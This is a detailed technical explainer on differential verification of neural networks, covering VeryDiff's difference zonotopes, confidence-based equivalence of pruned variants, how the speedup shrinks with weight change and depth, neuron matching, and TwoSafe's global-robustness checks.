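Teuber and colleagues write that differential verification "cannot help" with Top-1 equivalence if the lower end of the difference bound is negative, whatever kind of set the verifier uses to represent the neurons' values. In the appendix to the preprint, they say only that it "rarely helps".

The linear program has been proved sound, so the two networks are Top-1 equivalent if every maximum is zero or less. The measurements showing no benefit come from one tool, run on MNIST networks. The argument for the general limit rests on the sketch and has no formal proof.

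The argument is right if the verifier knows only the range of the difference. But a verifier may also know how the difference depends on the margin. Suppose all the variant's scores are exactly 0.9 times the reference's. The two networks then always choose the same class, because m′ = 0.9m. A verifier that knows the difference is −0.1m can prove this immediately, but one that knows only the range cannot, because the difference can be negative.

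VeryDiff's own rules can make use of such a formula. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let both networks compute h = ReLU(x). The reference scores A at h and B at a constant 0.5. The variant scores them at 0.9h and 0.45. Each network's zonotope gets its own noise term for the unstable neuron, which gives

m = 0.5x − 0.25 + 0.25e₁ and m′ = 0.45x − 0.225 + 0.225e₂.

With x = 0, e₁ = 1 and e₂ = −1, the margins are m = 0 and m′ = −0.45, so naive mode can't rule out a change of class. The difference zonotope is

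m′ − m = 0.025 − 0.05x − 0.025e₂,

which ranges over [−0.05, 0.1]. Its lower end is negative, as the argument requires, but it also equals −m′/9 for every x and e₂. The second constraint of the linear program therefore forces m′ = 0.9m, and VeryDiff can prove Top-1 equivalence without splitting.

So the limit isn't universal, even for zonotopes. The example is contrived, because pruning doesn't shrink every score by the same factor, and naive mode would also succeed after one split at x = 0. Still, "rarely helps" fits the evidence better than "cannot help". The largest speedups in the table, 17.4 and 4.2, also mean that the full version was faster on at least one query in each set, although a lucky guess at a counterexample could explain that. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, which Teuber co-wrote, also makes the milder claim that not all properties relating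 two runs benefit equally.

### Asking only the reference to be confident

Confidence-based equivalence, which Teuber and colleagues proposed under the name δ-Top-1 equivalence, has the missing gap built in, because it only covers inputs on which the reference's confidence is at least δ. Many classifiers turn their scores z into confidences with the softmax function, which gives class k the confidence

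e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

The confidences of all classes add up to 1.

On the inputs that the property covers, the variant has to choose the same class as the reference network, but its confidence doesn't have to reach δ. If it did, both networks would have to meet the same threshold, and a difference bound would fail for the same reason as before.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) introduced this use of confidence in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. They wanted to prove that small changes to an input never alter a network's decision, anywhere in its input space. No useful classifier can satisfy this, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. The paper therefore requires the decision to stay the same only when the network classifies one of the two inputs with high confidence.

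Top-1 equivalence is usually false on large regions, however good the verifier, because pruning almost always shifts the decision boundaries a little and the inputs between an old boundary and the new one change class. A confidence threshold excludes a strip on either side of the reference's boundary, so the variant's boundary can move within that strip without violating the property.

### From a confidence to a margin

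Softmax isn't linear, so it can't go into the linear program directly. But a high confidence implies a minimum lead over every other class, and that is a linear condition. Suppose class k has confidence at least δ. Multiplying out the fraction and collecting the terms for k on one side gives

(1 − δ)e^(zₖ) ≥ δ · (the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all other classes j).

Every term in the sum is positive, so the left side is also at least δe^(zⱼ) for each single rival j. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

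zₖ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

VeryDiff adds this number to the first constraint of the linear program, which becomes fₖ ≥ fₗ + ln(δ/(1 − δ)). Nothing else changes.

With two classes, the margin condition is exact. With more, it also accepts some inputs whose confidence is below δ. For example, if δ = 0.9 and one class leads each of four others by ln 9, its confidence is only 9/(9 + 4) ≈ 0.69.

| δ | Required margin | Lowest confidence let through with five classes |
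|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.996 |

The verifier checks all the inputs the property covers, plus some extra ones. The extra inputs can cause false alarms, but they can't lead to a false proof.

Athavale and colleagues had used a more complicated approximation. They rewrote softmax with a maximum and a sigmoid, and replaced the sigmoid with 35 straight segments. To make the result sound, they lowered the threshold by an amount that covers the worst error at any confidence. With five classes that amount is about 0.34, so a proof for a threshold of 0.9 has to cover confidences down to about 0.56. Teuber and colleagues proved that the error of their margin condition is always smaller than this, and that it vanishes as δ approaches 1. (They also think the older method adds together two errors that a finer analysis could separate,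 but their condition would still be more precise.)

If the networks' outputs differ by at most ε, a lead can shrink by at most 2ε, so this bound alone proves confidence-based equivalence whenever 2ε is at most the margin, ln(δ/(1 − δ)). If the MNIST scores feed into a softmax, the earlier tolerance of 1 is enough for δ = 0.9, because 2ε is then 2 and the margin is about 2.2. For δ = 0.5, the margin is zero, so no tolerance above zero is enough.

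Deciding the new property is also coNP-hard, which Teuber and colleagues proved by adapting their proof for Top-1 equivalence. They give the reference network two scores that always differ by ln(δ/(1 − δ)). Its confidence is then δ on every input, so the confidence condition excludes no inputs.

### Classifying particle jets

The main test used networks for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, which produces data faster than ordinary computers can process it. Custom hardware has to filter the data first, under strict time limits. A network that classifies particle jets (sprays of particles from a collision) could help with this filtering if it were small enough.

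Teuber and colleagues trained four such networks, with 16 inputs, five classes and between 40 and 160 hidden neurons. They made 40 variants by pruning 10 to 50 percent of the neurons and retraining for either a tenth of an epoch or a full epoch (one pass through the training data). The input regions were boxes reaching from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations, much larger than the surroundings of a single data point. With eight thresholds (0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and so on up to 0.9999999), there were 1,600 queries, each with a ten-minute limit.

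VeryDiff found real counterexamples to 1,427 of them. Many variants had changed a great deal. For example, pruning half the neurons of the smallest network cut its accuracy from 75 percent to 37 percent, even after retraining. The looseness of the margin condition caused few problems. The first alarm was false in 62 queries, and VeryDiff later found a real counterexample in 52 of those.

VeryDiff proved 77 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries that both proved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of about 325. It also gave stronger guarantees for 7 of the 10 variants about which α,β-CROWN proved anything, proving equivalence at a lower threshold, which covers more inputs. For the other 3, both tools proved equivalence only at a threshold of 0.9999999. α,β-CROWN again ran on a single processor thread. It also doesn't accept this kind of output condition directly, so Teuber and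 colleagues added a layer with 25 outputs to express it.

This large lead has little to do with difference tracking. Without the difference zonotope, VeryDiff still proved 73 queries:

| Proved by | Queries | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions of VeryDiff | 70 | – |
| Only with the difference zonotope | 7 | 0.9 to 0.9999 |
| Only without it | 3 | 0.9999999 |

Most of VeryDiff's advantage over α,β-CROWN must therefore come from the rest of its design, as it did on ACAS Xu.

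The difference zonotope did help at the more useful thresholds. Naive mode never proved a query at δ = 0.9. For one lightly pruned variant, the full version proved equivalence at that threshold in 300 seconds, while naive mode ran for the full ten minutes and made four times as many splits but covered only 19 percent of the region. At δ = 0.99, the full version was up to 677 times faster on queries that both versions proved.

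Gaining seven queries and losing three is weak evidence by itself. Teuber and colleagues found a clearer benefit with networks that distinguish two kinds of rice, for which the margin condition is exact. On variants they had pruned but not retrained, the difference zonotope added 37 proofs and lost one.

### Where the benefit should be largest

The speedup from the difference zonotope shrinks as δ approaches 1. At δ = 0.9999999, the reference must favour its class by a margin of about 16.1. In many subregions its zonotope can't reach that margin, so the linear program has no solution and VeryDiff can finish the subregion without considering the variant. Where the margin is reachable, it may be wide enough for the naive comparison to succeed despite its loose bounds. If so, the difference zonotope mostly adds running time, which is consistent with the three queries that only naive mode proved.

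Near δ = 0.5 the benefit should vanish for the opposite reason. The required margin falls to zero, and VeryDiff solves exactly the same linear program as for Top-1 equivalence. (With five classes, the property itself still excludes inputs on which no class reaches a confidence of one half, but the margin condition can't express that.)

Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the speedup is greatest at a threshold above 0.5 and no higher than 0.9. This would be convenient, because they expect equivalence at 0.5 to be false for most pruned networks, while thresholds above 0.999 cover too few inputs. The argument makes a peak in between plausible, but the particle-jet experiment doesn't locate it because it included no threshold between 0.5 and 0.9.

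### Relying on the reference's confidence

The reference alone decides which inputs the guarantee covers. Teuber and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user already trusts the reference, including its confidence. That is reasonable if the goal is to show that the variant behaves like the reference. But trusting a network's decisions is different from trusting its confidence. A network with 90 percent confidence is right about 90 percent of the time only if it is calibrated, and training for accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration.

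The effect of the threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in both networks doubles every margin without changing any decision. With two classes, an input with a margin of 1.2 goes from 77 to 92 percent confidence, so a threshold of 0.9 now covers it. The differences between the two networks also double, while the required margin stays at 2.2, which makes the proof harder. Halving the scores makes the proof easier, but it then covers fewer inputs.

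If the reference never reaches δ in the region, even an unrelated variant satisfies the property. A proof at a given threshold is therefore much more informative when reported with the share of realistic inputs that reach it. The same applies to confidence conditions on a single network. Athavale and colleagues studied a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and checked whether changing a person's ethnicity could change the prediction. They found counterexamples at a confidence threshold of 0.99 and proved fairness only at 0.999, so the proof does not cover people whose cases the network classifies with lower confidence.

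## Weight change and depth: how the speedup shrinks

Even when the property suits difference tracking, the speedup depends on how much the weights have changed and how many layers the networks have. Teuber and colleagues list larger weight differences and accumulating ReLU approximations as limits of VeryDiff. Applying the one-layer affine rule layer by layer from input to output shows how both build up.

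### From one layer to many

For layer k, let dₖ be the difference after the layer and aₖ the reference's values there. Let ΔWₖ and Δbₖ be the changes in the weights and constants, and Eₖ the error that the ReLU step adds. In ReluDiff's form, the rule is

dₖ = W′ₖdₖ₋₁ + ΔWₖaₖ₋₁ + Δbₖ + Eₖ.

(This ignores the fact that a ReLU can also shrink or erase the difference it receives.) Since d₀ = 0, substituting each layer into the next gives, for three layers,

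d₃ = W′₃W′₂(ΔW₁a₀ + Δb₁ + E₁) + W′₃(ΔW₂a₁ + Δb₂ + E₂) + (ΔW₃a₂ + Δb₃ + E₃).

Every layer adds a term for its weight change and a term for its ReLU error, and the weights of all later layers multiply both. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives a bound in which the sizes of the later layers' weights likewise multiply each layer's change.

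The weight terms mostly describe a real difference between the networks, which no verifier can remove. The error terms come from approximation, so splitting can reduce them.

Where the change occurs also matters. If an engineer retrains only the output layer, every hidden difference is zero, and the output difference is ΔW_L·a_{L−1} + Δb_L. The hidden layers' approximation errors then enter only through a_{L−1}, scaled by the weight change. The naive comparison would still give the two networks' identical hidden layers separate, full-size noise terms.

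### An illustration with one neuron per layer

The numbers in this illustration don't come from any tool or experiment. Suppose each layer has a single neuron without a ReLU, the input x lies in [−1, 1], every reference weight is 1 and every variant weight is 1 + c. After L layers, the reference outputs x and the variant outputs (1 + c)ᴸx.

With plain intervals, the rule bounds the difference by (1 + c)ᴸ − 1 in either direction, which is exact. The naive comparison gives (1 + c)ᴸ + 1. (Symbolic bounds would be exact for both methods, because nothing here is nonlinear. The intervals stand in for the information that real networks lose at unstable neurons.)

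The last column of the table measures the work needed to prove ε-equivalence from the bounds, by showing how many equal parts the naive comparison must cut the input range into when ε is 10 percent above the true maximum difference. Difference tracking can always prove it with the whole range as a single part.

| Weight change c | Layers | Difference bound | Naive bound | Difference bound as a share of naive | Parts for the naive comparison |
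|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.21 | 2.21 | 9.5% | 96 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.46 | 2.46 | 19% | 44 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 60% | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 17 | 88% | 2 |

In every row, the naive bound is too large by exactly 2 because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. This excess is almost the whole bound when the weights have barely changed, but only a small part of the bound of 17 after four layers with doubled weights. Difference tracking is exact in every row, but its advantage shrinks because the real difference has grown.

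If each layer also adds an approximation error of 0.1, the difference bound grows further. With c = 0.1, the four errors, multiplied by the later weights, add 0.1 · (1.331 + 1.21 + 1.1 + 1) = 0.46, which doubles the four-layer bound from 0.46 to 0.93. VeryDiff would get 0.86, because it multiplies earlier differences by the reference's weights, which are smaller here. With c = 1, the same errors add 1.5 to a bound of 15. With c = 0.01, the weight changes contribute only 0.04 and the errors 0.41. In this model, precision at the ReLUs matters most when the weights have hardly changed, which may partly explain why NeuroDiff's tighter bounds helped so much on networks truncated to 16 bits.

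The percentages in the table depend only on the relative weight change. If the weights were w and w(1 + c), both bounds would be multiplied by wᴸ, so their ratio would stay the same.

The expression (1 + c)ᴸ − 1 also appears in research on training. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, wanted to know how far an optimizer can move a network's weights before its behaviour changes too much. They proved that the relative change in the output is at most a constant factor times

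(1 + ‖ΔW₁‖/‖W₁‖) · … · (1 + ‖ΔW_L‖/‖W_L‖) − 1.

The constant depends on how unevenly the weight matrices stretch their inputs. If the largest stretch is ten times the smallest, the constant is at least 10⁸ for four layers. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover ReLU, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the form of the growth than for its size.

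Their experiment supports that form. They trained a 2-layer and a 16-layer network to classify MNIST digits, then shifted every weight matrix by the same fraction of its size. In the 16-layer network, the loss and the change in the gradient grew roughly exponentially with that fraction, while the 2-layer network was much less sensitive. They used no verifier, so this growth is a real change in behaviour. Bernstein's thesis, *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022), gives similar bounds for deep networks without ReLUs.

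### How ReLU errors multiply

A constant error per layer is a simplification, because the error grows with the difference between the networks. At a pair of unstable neurons, VeryDiff turns a difference d in [−D, D] into 0.5d + 0.5De, where e is a new noise term in [−1, 1]. The range is still [−D, D], but half of it now comes from a term that no other neuron in the layer shares, so that half can't cancel against the other neurons' terms in the next layer.

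This can loosen the difference bound considerably in a wide layer. Suppose that 100 such pairs each have a difference of up to 0.01 and all feed one neuron in the next layer through weights of 0.1 or −0.1. The fresh terms alone contribute 100 · 0.1 · 0.005 = 0.05, whatever the signs of the weights, so the difference bound grows by a factor of at least 5. Two more layers of the same kind would raise the bound to 1.25. If only 20 of the 100 pairs were unstable, the factor from this source would be 1, and the growth would stop.

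Teuber and colleagues call this accumulation of errors across layers the wrapping effect. Paulsen and colleagues had already warned in the ReluDiff paper that approximation errors grow quickly from layer to layer, "sometimes exponentially".

Single-network verifiers have the same problem. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, avoid it by building the network as the difference of two subnetworks whose outputs never fall when an input rises. Evaluating both subnetworks at two opposite corners of the input box is then enough to bound the output. On deep networks of this kind, these bounds were tighter than those from zonotopes, which suggests that accumulated error made up a good part of the zonotopes' width. But the method needs this structure, so it doesn't help with a network already trained in the usual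 way.

The other remedy is splitting the problem into cases. A verifier can split on inputs, on individual neurons, or on the sign of a neuron's difference. Fukuda and colleagues split on the sign of the difference when they compare two runs of one network.

### The rice networks

VeryDiff's experiment with rice classifiers measures the effect of weight change most directly. The networks classify a photographed grain as one of two varieties, Cammeo or Osmancik, using seven features such as its perimeter. Three of the four networks have two hidden layers, with 20, 40 or 80 neurons per layer. The fourth has four hidden layers of 40 neurons each.

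Teuber and colleagues made two sets of variants and checked confidence-based equivalence on boxes reaching from 0.5 to 3 standard deviations, with ten minutes per query:

| | Pruned only | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed | 10–50% | 10–90% |
| Further training | none | 5 epochs |
| Queries | 640 | 1,152 |
| Proved with and without the difference zonotope | 199 | 339 |
| Proved only with it | 37 | 8 |
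| Proved only without it | 1 | none reported |

The original networks were about 93 percent accurate. Without retraining, accuracy fell only when half the neurons were removed. With retraining, even variants without 90 percent of their original neurons recovered to 92 or 93 percent.

For the queries that both modes proved, Teuber and colleagues plotted the speedup from the difference zonotope against the total absolute difference between the two networks' weights. When this difference was below 20, median speedups reached more than 100x, and some speedups exceeded 1,000x. The method did best when the difference was below 100, and larger differences reduced the speedup.

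The increase in the number of proofs follows a similar pattern. The difference zonotope raised the number by 18 percent (from 200 to 236) for the variants that were only pruned, but by 2 percent (from 339 to 347) for those that were also retrained.

### What the weight total leaves out

This trend fits the unrolled formula, but the experiment doesn't isolate its cause. Teuber and colleagues point out that heavier pruning, retraining and pruning in more layers all increase the total. The retrained variants had also lost up to 90 percent of their neurons, compared with at most 50 percent in the other set, so the smaller gain there may not be due to retraining.

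VeryDiff's rules suggest that pruning may be the reason the speedup shrinks. A removed neuron is replaced by a dummy that outputs zero, so the difference at that pair is minus the reference neuron's output, which is also what the naive comparison would compute. Difference tracking can therefore improve the bound only at pairs where both neurons remain, and removing 90 percent of the neurons leaves few such pairs.

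The confidence threshold may also explain part of the trend. A variant that has changed a lot is probably equivalent to the reference only at high thresholds or on small boxes, and high thresholds reduce the speedup on their own.

The total is also a poor measure of change because it doesn't account for network size. Not counting constants, the smallest rice network has 580 weights and the one with two layers of 80 has 7,120. A total difference of 20 is an average change of 0.034 per weight in the smaller network and 0.003 in the larger.

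The total also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in behaviour. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but doing this to both networks can change the total considerably. The layer-by-layer ratio that Bernstein and colleagues use would be a better scale, because it stays the same when a whole weight matrix is multiplied by the same constant in both networks.

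The MNIST results show that a total weight change of 100 can't be a general limit. The smallest of the pruned and retrained MNIST networks has 89,400 weights, so an average change of just over 0.001 per weight is enough to reach that total. Pruning at least 21 percent of the weights and then retraining probably changed the weights by more than that on average. Yet the difference zonotope more than quadrupled the number of ε-equivalence proofs on this set, probably because splitting helps far less with images than with the rice networks' seven inputs.

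The plot also covers only queries that both modes solved, so it omits 45 that only the difference zonotope could prove. It therefore probably understates the benefit, and it can't show whether including those queries would make the decline steeper or shallower.

### Two hidden layers against four

The difference zonotope helped less with four hidden layers than with two, on both the rice and the particle-jet networks. Teuber and colleagues attribute this partly to larger weight differences, since a deeper network has more layers to prune, and conjecture that the wrapping effect also contributes. They advise making networks wider rather than deeper if their equivalence will be verified.

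Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. The rice network with four layers of 40 has 5,160 weights, and the one with two layers of 40 has 1,960, so pruning the same share of both will usually produce a larger total difference in the deeper one. The jet experiment may also have had few deep variants to compare. Removing 30 percent or more of the neurons from the four-layer network cut its accuracy from 75 percent to about 35 percent, even after retraining, and such variants are unlikely to be equivalent to the reference at a useful threshold.

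A fairer test would compare the rice network with four layers of 40 neurons to the one with two layers of 80, at the same relative weight change. Both have 160 hidden neurons, and the wider one has more weights. The advice to prefer width depends on the result, because width can also increase the error. In the calculation with 100 pairs, the error grew by a factor of 5 per layer because so many neurons fed into the next layer.

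*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* compares a network with itself on two slightly different inputs, so it gives some idea of how depth affects differential verification when the weights don't change. Its tool, which uses VeryDiff's propagation code, proved a confidence-based property for an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers, although some of the proofs took nearly two hours. Differential verification can therefore handle six layers in principle, at least for a network with five inputs.

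### The cost of tracking the difference

Tracking the difference takes extra time on every subregion, whether or not it helps. Fingerhut and colleagues note that the computation needed to pass a zonotope through a network grows with the number of noise terms, which grows with the number of neurons. VeryDiff's difference zonotope can have more terms than either network's zonotope, because it contains the terms of both and adds its own.

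The smallest jet network has 16 inputs and 40 hidden neurons. If all 40 were unstable in both networks, each network's zonotope would have 16 + 40 = 56 noise terms by the output layer, and the difference zonotope could have 16 + 3 · 40 = 136. At that layer, the naive version would multiply 56 + 56 = 112 columns of coefficients by a weight matrix. The full version would also multiply 136 columns for the old difference and 56 for the weight change, for a total of 304, or about 2.7 times as much work.

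The measured slowdowns are smaller, because part of the work is the same in both modes and usually not every neuron is unstable. On the pruned ACAS Xu networks, the difference zonotope made the median query take about 25 percent longer. For the jet query that only the full version could prove at a threshold of 0.9, the split counts imply that each of the full version's splits took about twice as long as a split in naive mode.

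The difference zonotope therefore speeds up a proof only if it reduces the number of passes by a larger factor than it lengthens each pass. In the last row of the illustration, the naive comparison fails on the whole region and then succeeds on both halves, which takes three passes. If tracking the difference made each pass take 2.7 times as long, the two methods would take about the same time. On a query that both methods can prove in a single pass, difference tracking is slower.

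VeryDiff computes both networks' zonotopes anyway, so it could avoid some of this computation by checking the naive bound first and computing the difference zonotope only if that check fails. It would have to store the zonotopes from every layer in the meantime.

### Networks with their neurons in a different order

Two networks trained separately can compute nearly the same function even though their weights look far apart, as *Model Merging* (2026) explains. This is possible because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change the network's function, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match.

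This matters because ReluDiff and VeryDiff pair neurons by position. Suppose the reference has two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and outputs the first minus the second, with x in [−1, 1]. The variant is the same network with the two neurons swapped. The absolute weight differences sum to 8, although each network's absolute weights sum to only 4. VeryDiff's rules bound the output difference by [−3, 3], while subtracting the two zonotopes gives [−1, 1]. Pairing the neurons correctly gives a bound of exactly zero.

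So difference tracking can be worse than the naive comparison if the pairs are wrong. The remedy is to match the neurons first. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) describes a fast way to do this from the weights alone:

1. Pick a hidden layer and score every possible pair of neurons. The score multiplies corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and adds up the products, using the current order of the neighbouring layers.
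2. Choose the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score, and reorder the layer accordingly.
3. Repeat for the other layers, in random order, until nothing changes.

In the example, the reference's first neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Its score is 1 · (−1) + 1 · (−1) = −2 with the variant's first neuron and 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 2 with the variant's second, so the algorithm swaps the variant's first and second neurons.

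The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best order, but reordering never changes what the variant computes, so a poor match can't make a proof wrong and at worst gives a loose bound. The matching needs to run only once, before the first pass, and every subregion benefits from it. Sorting both networks' neurons by their weights or constants would be simpler, but quantization makes many tiny changes, and *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a tiny change can swap two neurons with similar values in the sorted order.

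Most variants in this literature don't need matching. Quantization leaves every neuron in its place, and so does pruning if the dummy neurons go where the removed ones were. If the pruning software closes the gaps and the dummies are then added at the end of the layer, many of the remaining neurons will be paired with the wrong neurons in the reference network.

It is less clear whether retraining reorders neurons, since a variant starts with the reference's order but could drift away from it. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) studied networks that began training with identical weights and diverged after a small perturbation. In ResNets, a family of image networks, pairs that had moved further apart tended to have more reordered neurons, but the correlation was weak. In the transformers it tested, the matching algorithm found no reordering. So when a retrained variant is far from its reference,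 most of the distance probably comes from weight changes other than reordering, and matching can't remove those.

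## Two inputs to one network: difference tracking without any weight change

Difference tracking also works when both copies of a network have the same weights and only their inputs differ. The layer-by-layer error formula then loses its terms for changed weights and constants, which leaves

dₖ = Wₖdₖ₋₁ + Eₖ.

Here d₀ is the difference between the two inputs and Eₖ is the error from the ReLU step. Affine steps are exact as long as the verifier keeps its formulas, so all the over-approximation error in the final bound comes from the ReLUs.

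Several useful properties compare two or more runs of one network:

- **Monotonicity:** raising a particular input never lowers the output. Here d₀ is zero except in that input, where it is never negative.
- **Robustness to universal perturbations:** no single perturbation, added to every image in a given set, makes the network misclassify all of them. Two images receive the same perturbation, so it cancels and d₀ is a known constant.
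- **Global robustness:** if two inputs anywhere in the region differ by at most ρ, the outputs differ by at most ε (or, for a classifier, the class stays the same). Here d₀ can be anything in [−ρ, ρ].

### DiffPoly and RaVeN

*Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) introduced DiffPoly, which bounds the difference between two runs at every neuron with a lower and an upper formula. The paper's verifier, RaVeN, passes these formulas and the bounds for each run to a linear program. DiffPoly has rules for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid.

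According to Fukuda and colleagues, DiffPoly distinguishes the same nine combinations of neuron states for ReLU as the tools that compare two networks. If both neurons are unstable and their difference can have either sign, DiffPoly uses the same two slanted lines as NeuroDiff.

For example, let y = 2x − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1], and raise x by some d between 0 and 0.5. The output can't fall, because its slope is always 1 or 2. But if the verifier bounds ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + d) separately, the errors in those bounds allow y to fall by 0.5 even when d is zero. With difference tracking, the ReLU's output rises by some z between 0 and d, so y rises by 2d − z, which is at least d. This proves monotonicity in one pass. The proof needs the bound z ≤ d as a formula, because plain intervals for 2d and z give only [0, 1] − [0, 0.5] = [−0.5, 1].

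Banerjee and colleagues report that RaVeN is substantially more precise than their baselines across many datasets, networks and properties. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) had already used the slanted lines for two runs of one network in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, and their paper gives a better sense of the size of the effect. Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1], each of which may change by up to 0.1. The hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5x₁), and the output is ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

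The value entering each hidden ReLU changes by at most 0.15, and the lines turn a change of d into 0.5d ± 0.075. In h₁ − h₂, the two 0.5d terms contribute at most 0.1 and the errors 0.15, for a total of 0.25. The output ReLU raises the bound to 0.275, while the true maximum is 0.2. (The last step uses a looser range of ±0.3 for the value entering the output ReLU. With ±0.25, the final bound would stay at 0.25.)

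If the two copies are linked only at their inputs, the bound is much looser. The paper gives [−2.85, 1.5], but this can't be right, because swapping the two runs negates the difference, so the interval should be symmetric about zero. Each output also lies in [0, 1.44], so the bound should be no wider than ±1.44, which is still about seven times the true range.

On four small networks that predict cars' fuel consumption, Wang and colleagues' bounds exceeded the exact values by 13 to 40 percent, with half of the ReLUs encoded exactly. For a network with 64 hidden neurons, their method took 50 seconds, while neither exact method finished within a day. Their method took 3.5 hours on an image network with more than 5,000 hidden neurons. The bounds for that network were just under three times the largest changes found by an attack, and the true maximum lies between the two.

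### A starting difference that is not zero

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* adapts VeryDiff to global robustness in a tool called TwoSafe. TwoSafe can reuse VeryDiff's rules for affine and ReLU steps, but not its starting assumption that the inputs are identical and so have a difference of zero.

Suppose that a single input x ranges over [0, 1], and that the second run's input x′ lies in the same range, within 0.1 of x. The obvious encodings all fail:

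- **The same zonotope for both.** Both inputs become 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and the difference becomes 0.1e₂. This is unsound. The two input zonotopes contain only pairs of equal inputs, so a proof could miss the pair 0 and 0.1.
- **Independent zonotopes.** The inputs become 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and 0.5 + 0.5e₂, and subtracting them gives a range of ±1, ten times too wide. A separate term 0.1e₃ for the difference would fix the range, but it would have no link to either input, so nothing could cancel later.
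- **An extra term for the second input.** Setting x′ = x + 0.1e₂ lets x′ range over [−0.1, 1.1], so the verifier may report violations outside the region.

TwoSafe instead divides the perturbation between the two runs:

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

x′ − x = 0.05e₃ − 0.05e₂

The shared term e₁ puts both inputs in the same neighbourhood, and e₂ and e₃ move each one by up to 0.05. The paper calls sets built this way "differential halo zonotopes" and proves in the proof assistant Isabelle that they contain exactly the allowed input pairs.

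The shared terms make the ReLU rules more precise. When a neuron is unstable in the first run and active in the second, VeryDiff's rule adds a multiple of the first run's zonotope to the difference. Applying this rule directly to these inputs with a multiple of 0.5 gives the exact range of the sum, [−0.05, 0.55]. An unlinked term for the difference would give the wider range [−0.1, 0.6].

Input splitting also had to change. TwoSafe splits a noise term, because cutting the range at 0.5 for both runs would lose the pair 0.49 and 0.51, whose members fall in different halves. Splitting e₁ at zero produces the ranges [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], which overlap just enough that each allowed pair fits inside at least one of them. TwoSafe can also split e₂ or e₃, which narrows the difference directly.

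### Requiring confidence in one run or in both

TwoSafe can check the original property from Athavale and colleagues, which requires the two runs to agree if at least one reaches a confidence threshold δ. The 2026 paper adds a weaker property that requires agreement only when both do. The weaker property suits a system that rejects uncertain classifications or passes them to a person.

The weaker property tolerates a looser difference bound. With two classes, confidence δ corresponds to a margin of t = ln(δ/(1 − δ)). The margin has to fall from t to zero to violate the original property, but from t to −t, twice as far, to violate the weaker one. In the paper's example, the two scores are x and 0, δ is 0.75 and inputs may differ by up to 1.5. The inputs 1.1 and −0.4 violate the original property, but the weaker one holds because two confident inputs of different classes are at least 2.2 apart.

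The table shows some of TwoSafe's results, with a limit of two hours per query. A time means that it proved the property.

| Network | ρ | δ | One run confident | Both runs confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle jets, 80 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| Particle jets | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | 58 s |
| Particle jets | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s |
| ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | 6,914 s |
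| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| Activity recognition, 500 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7 s |

The weaker property sometimes took longer to prove than the original, although a proof of the original implies the weaker one at the same threshold. Trying the original first would have saved 37 seconds on the particle-jet network at δ = 0.9.

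The baseline was Athavale and colleagues' 2024 tool, which runs the general verifier Marabou on two copies of the network. It proved nothing about the three networks in the table because it timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples. The paper attributes this to the baseline's coarser approximation of softmax. The only network on which both tools succeeded has seven hidden neurons and predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. For the original property, TwoSafe took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds on this network and the baseline took 2.0 to 2.2. For the weaker property, the two tools were about equally fast.

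TwoSafe clearly proves more, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from tracking the difference, because the tools also use different solvers and softmax approximations, and the paper doesn't test TwoSafe without its difference zonotope. The best evidence for the zonotopes is the activity-recognition network, where TwoSafe needed no splits for any of its proofs despite the 561 inputs. That network may be an easy case, though, because its training penalized large weights, and small weights amplify a difference less from layer to layer.

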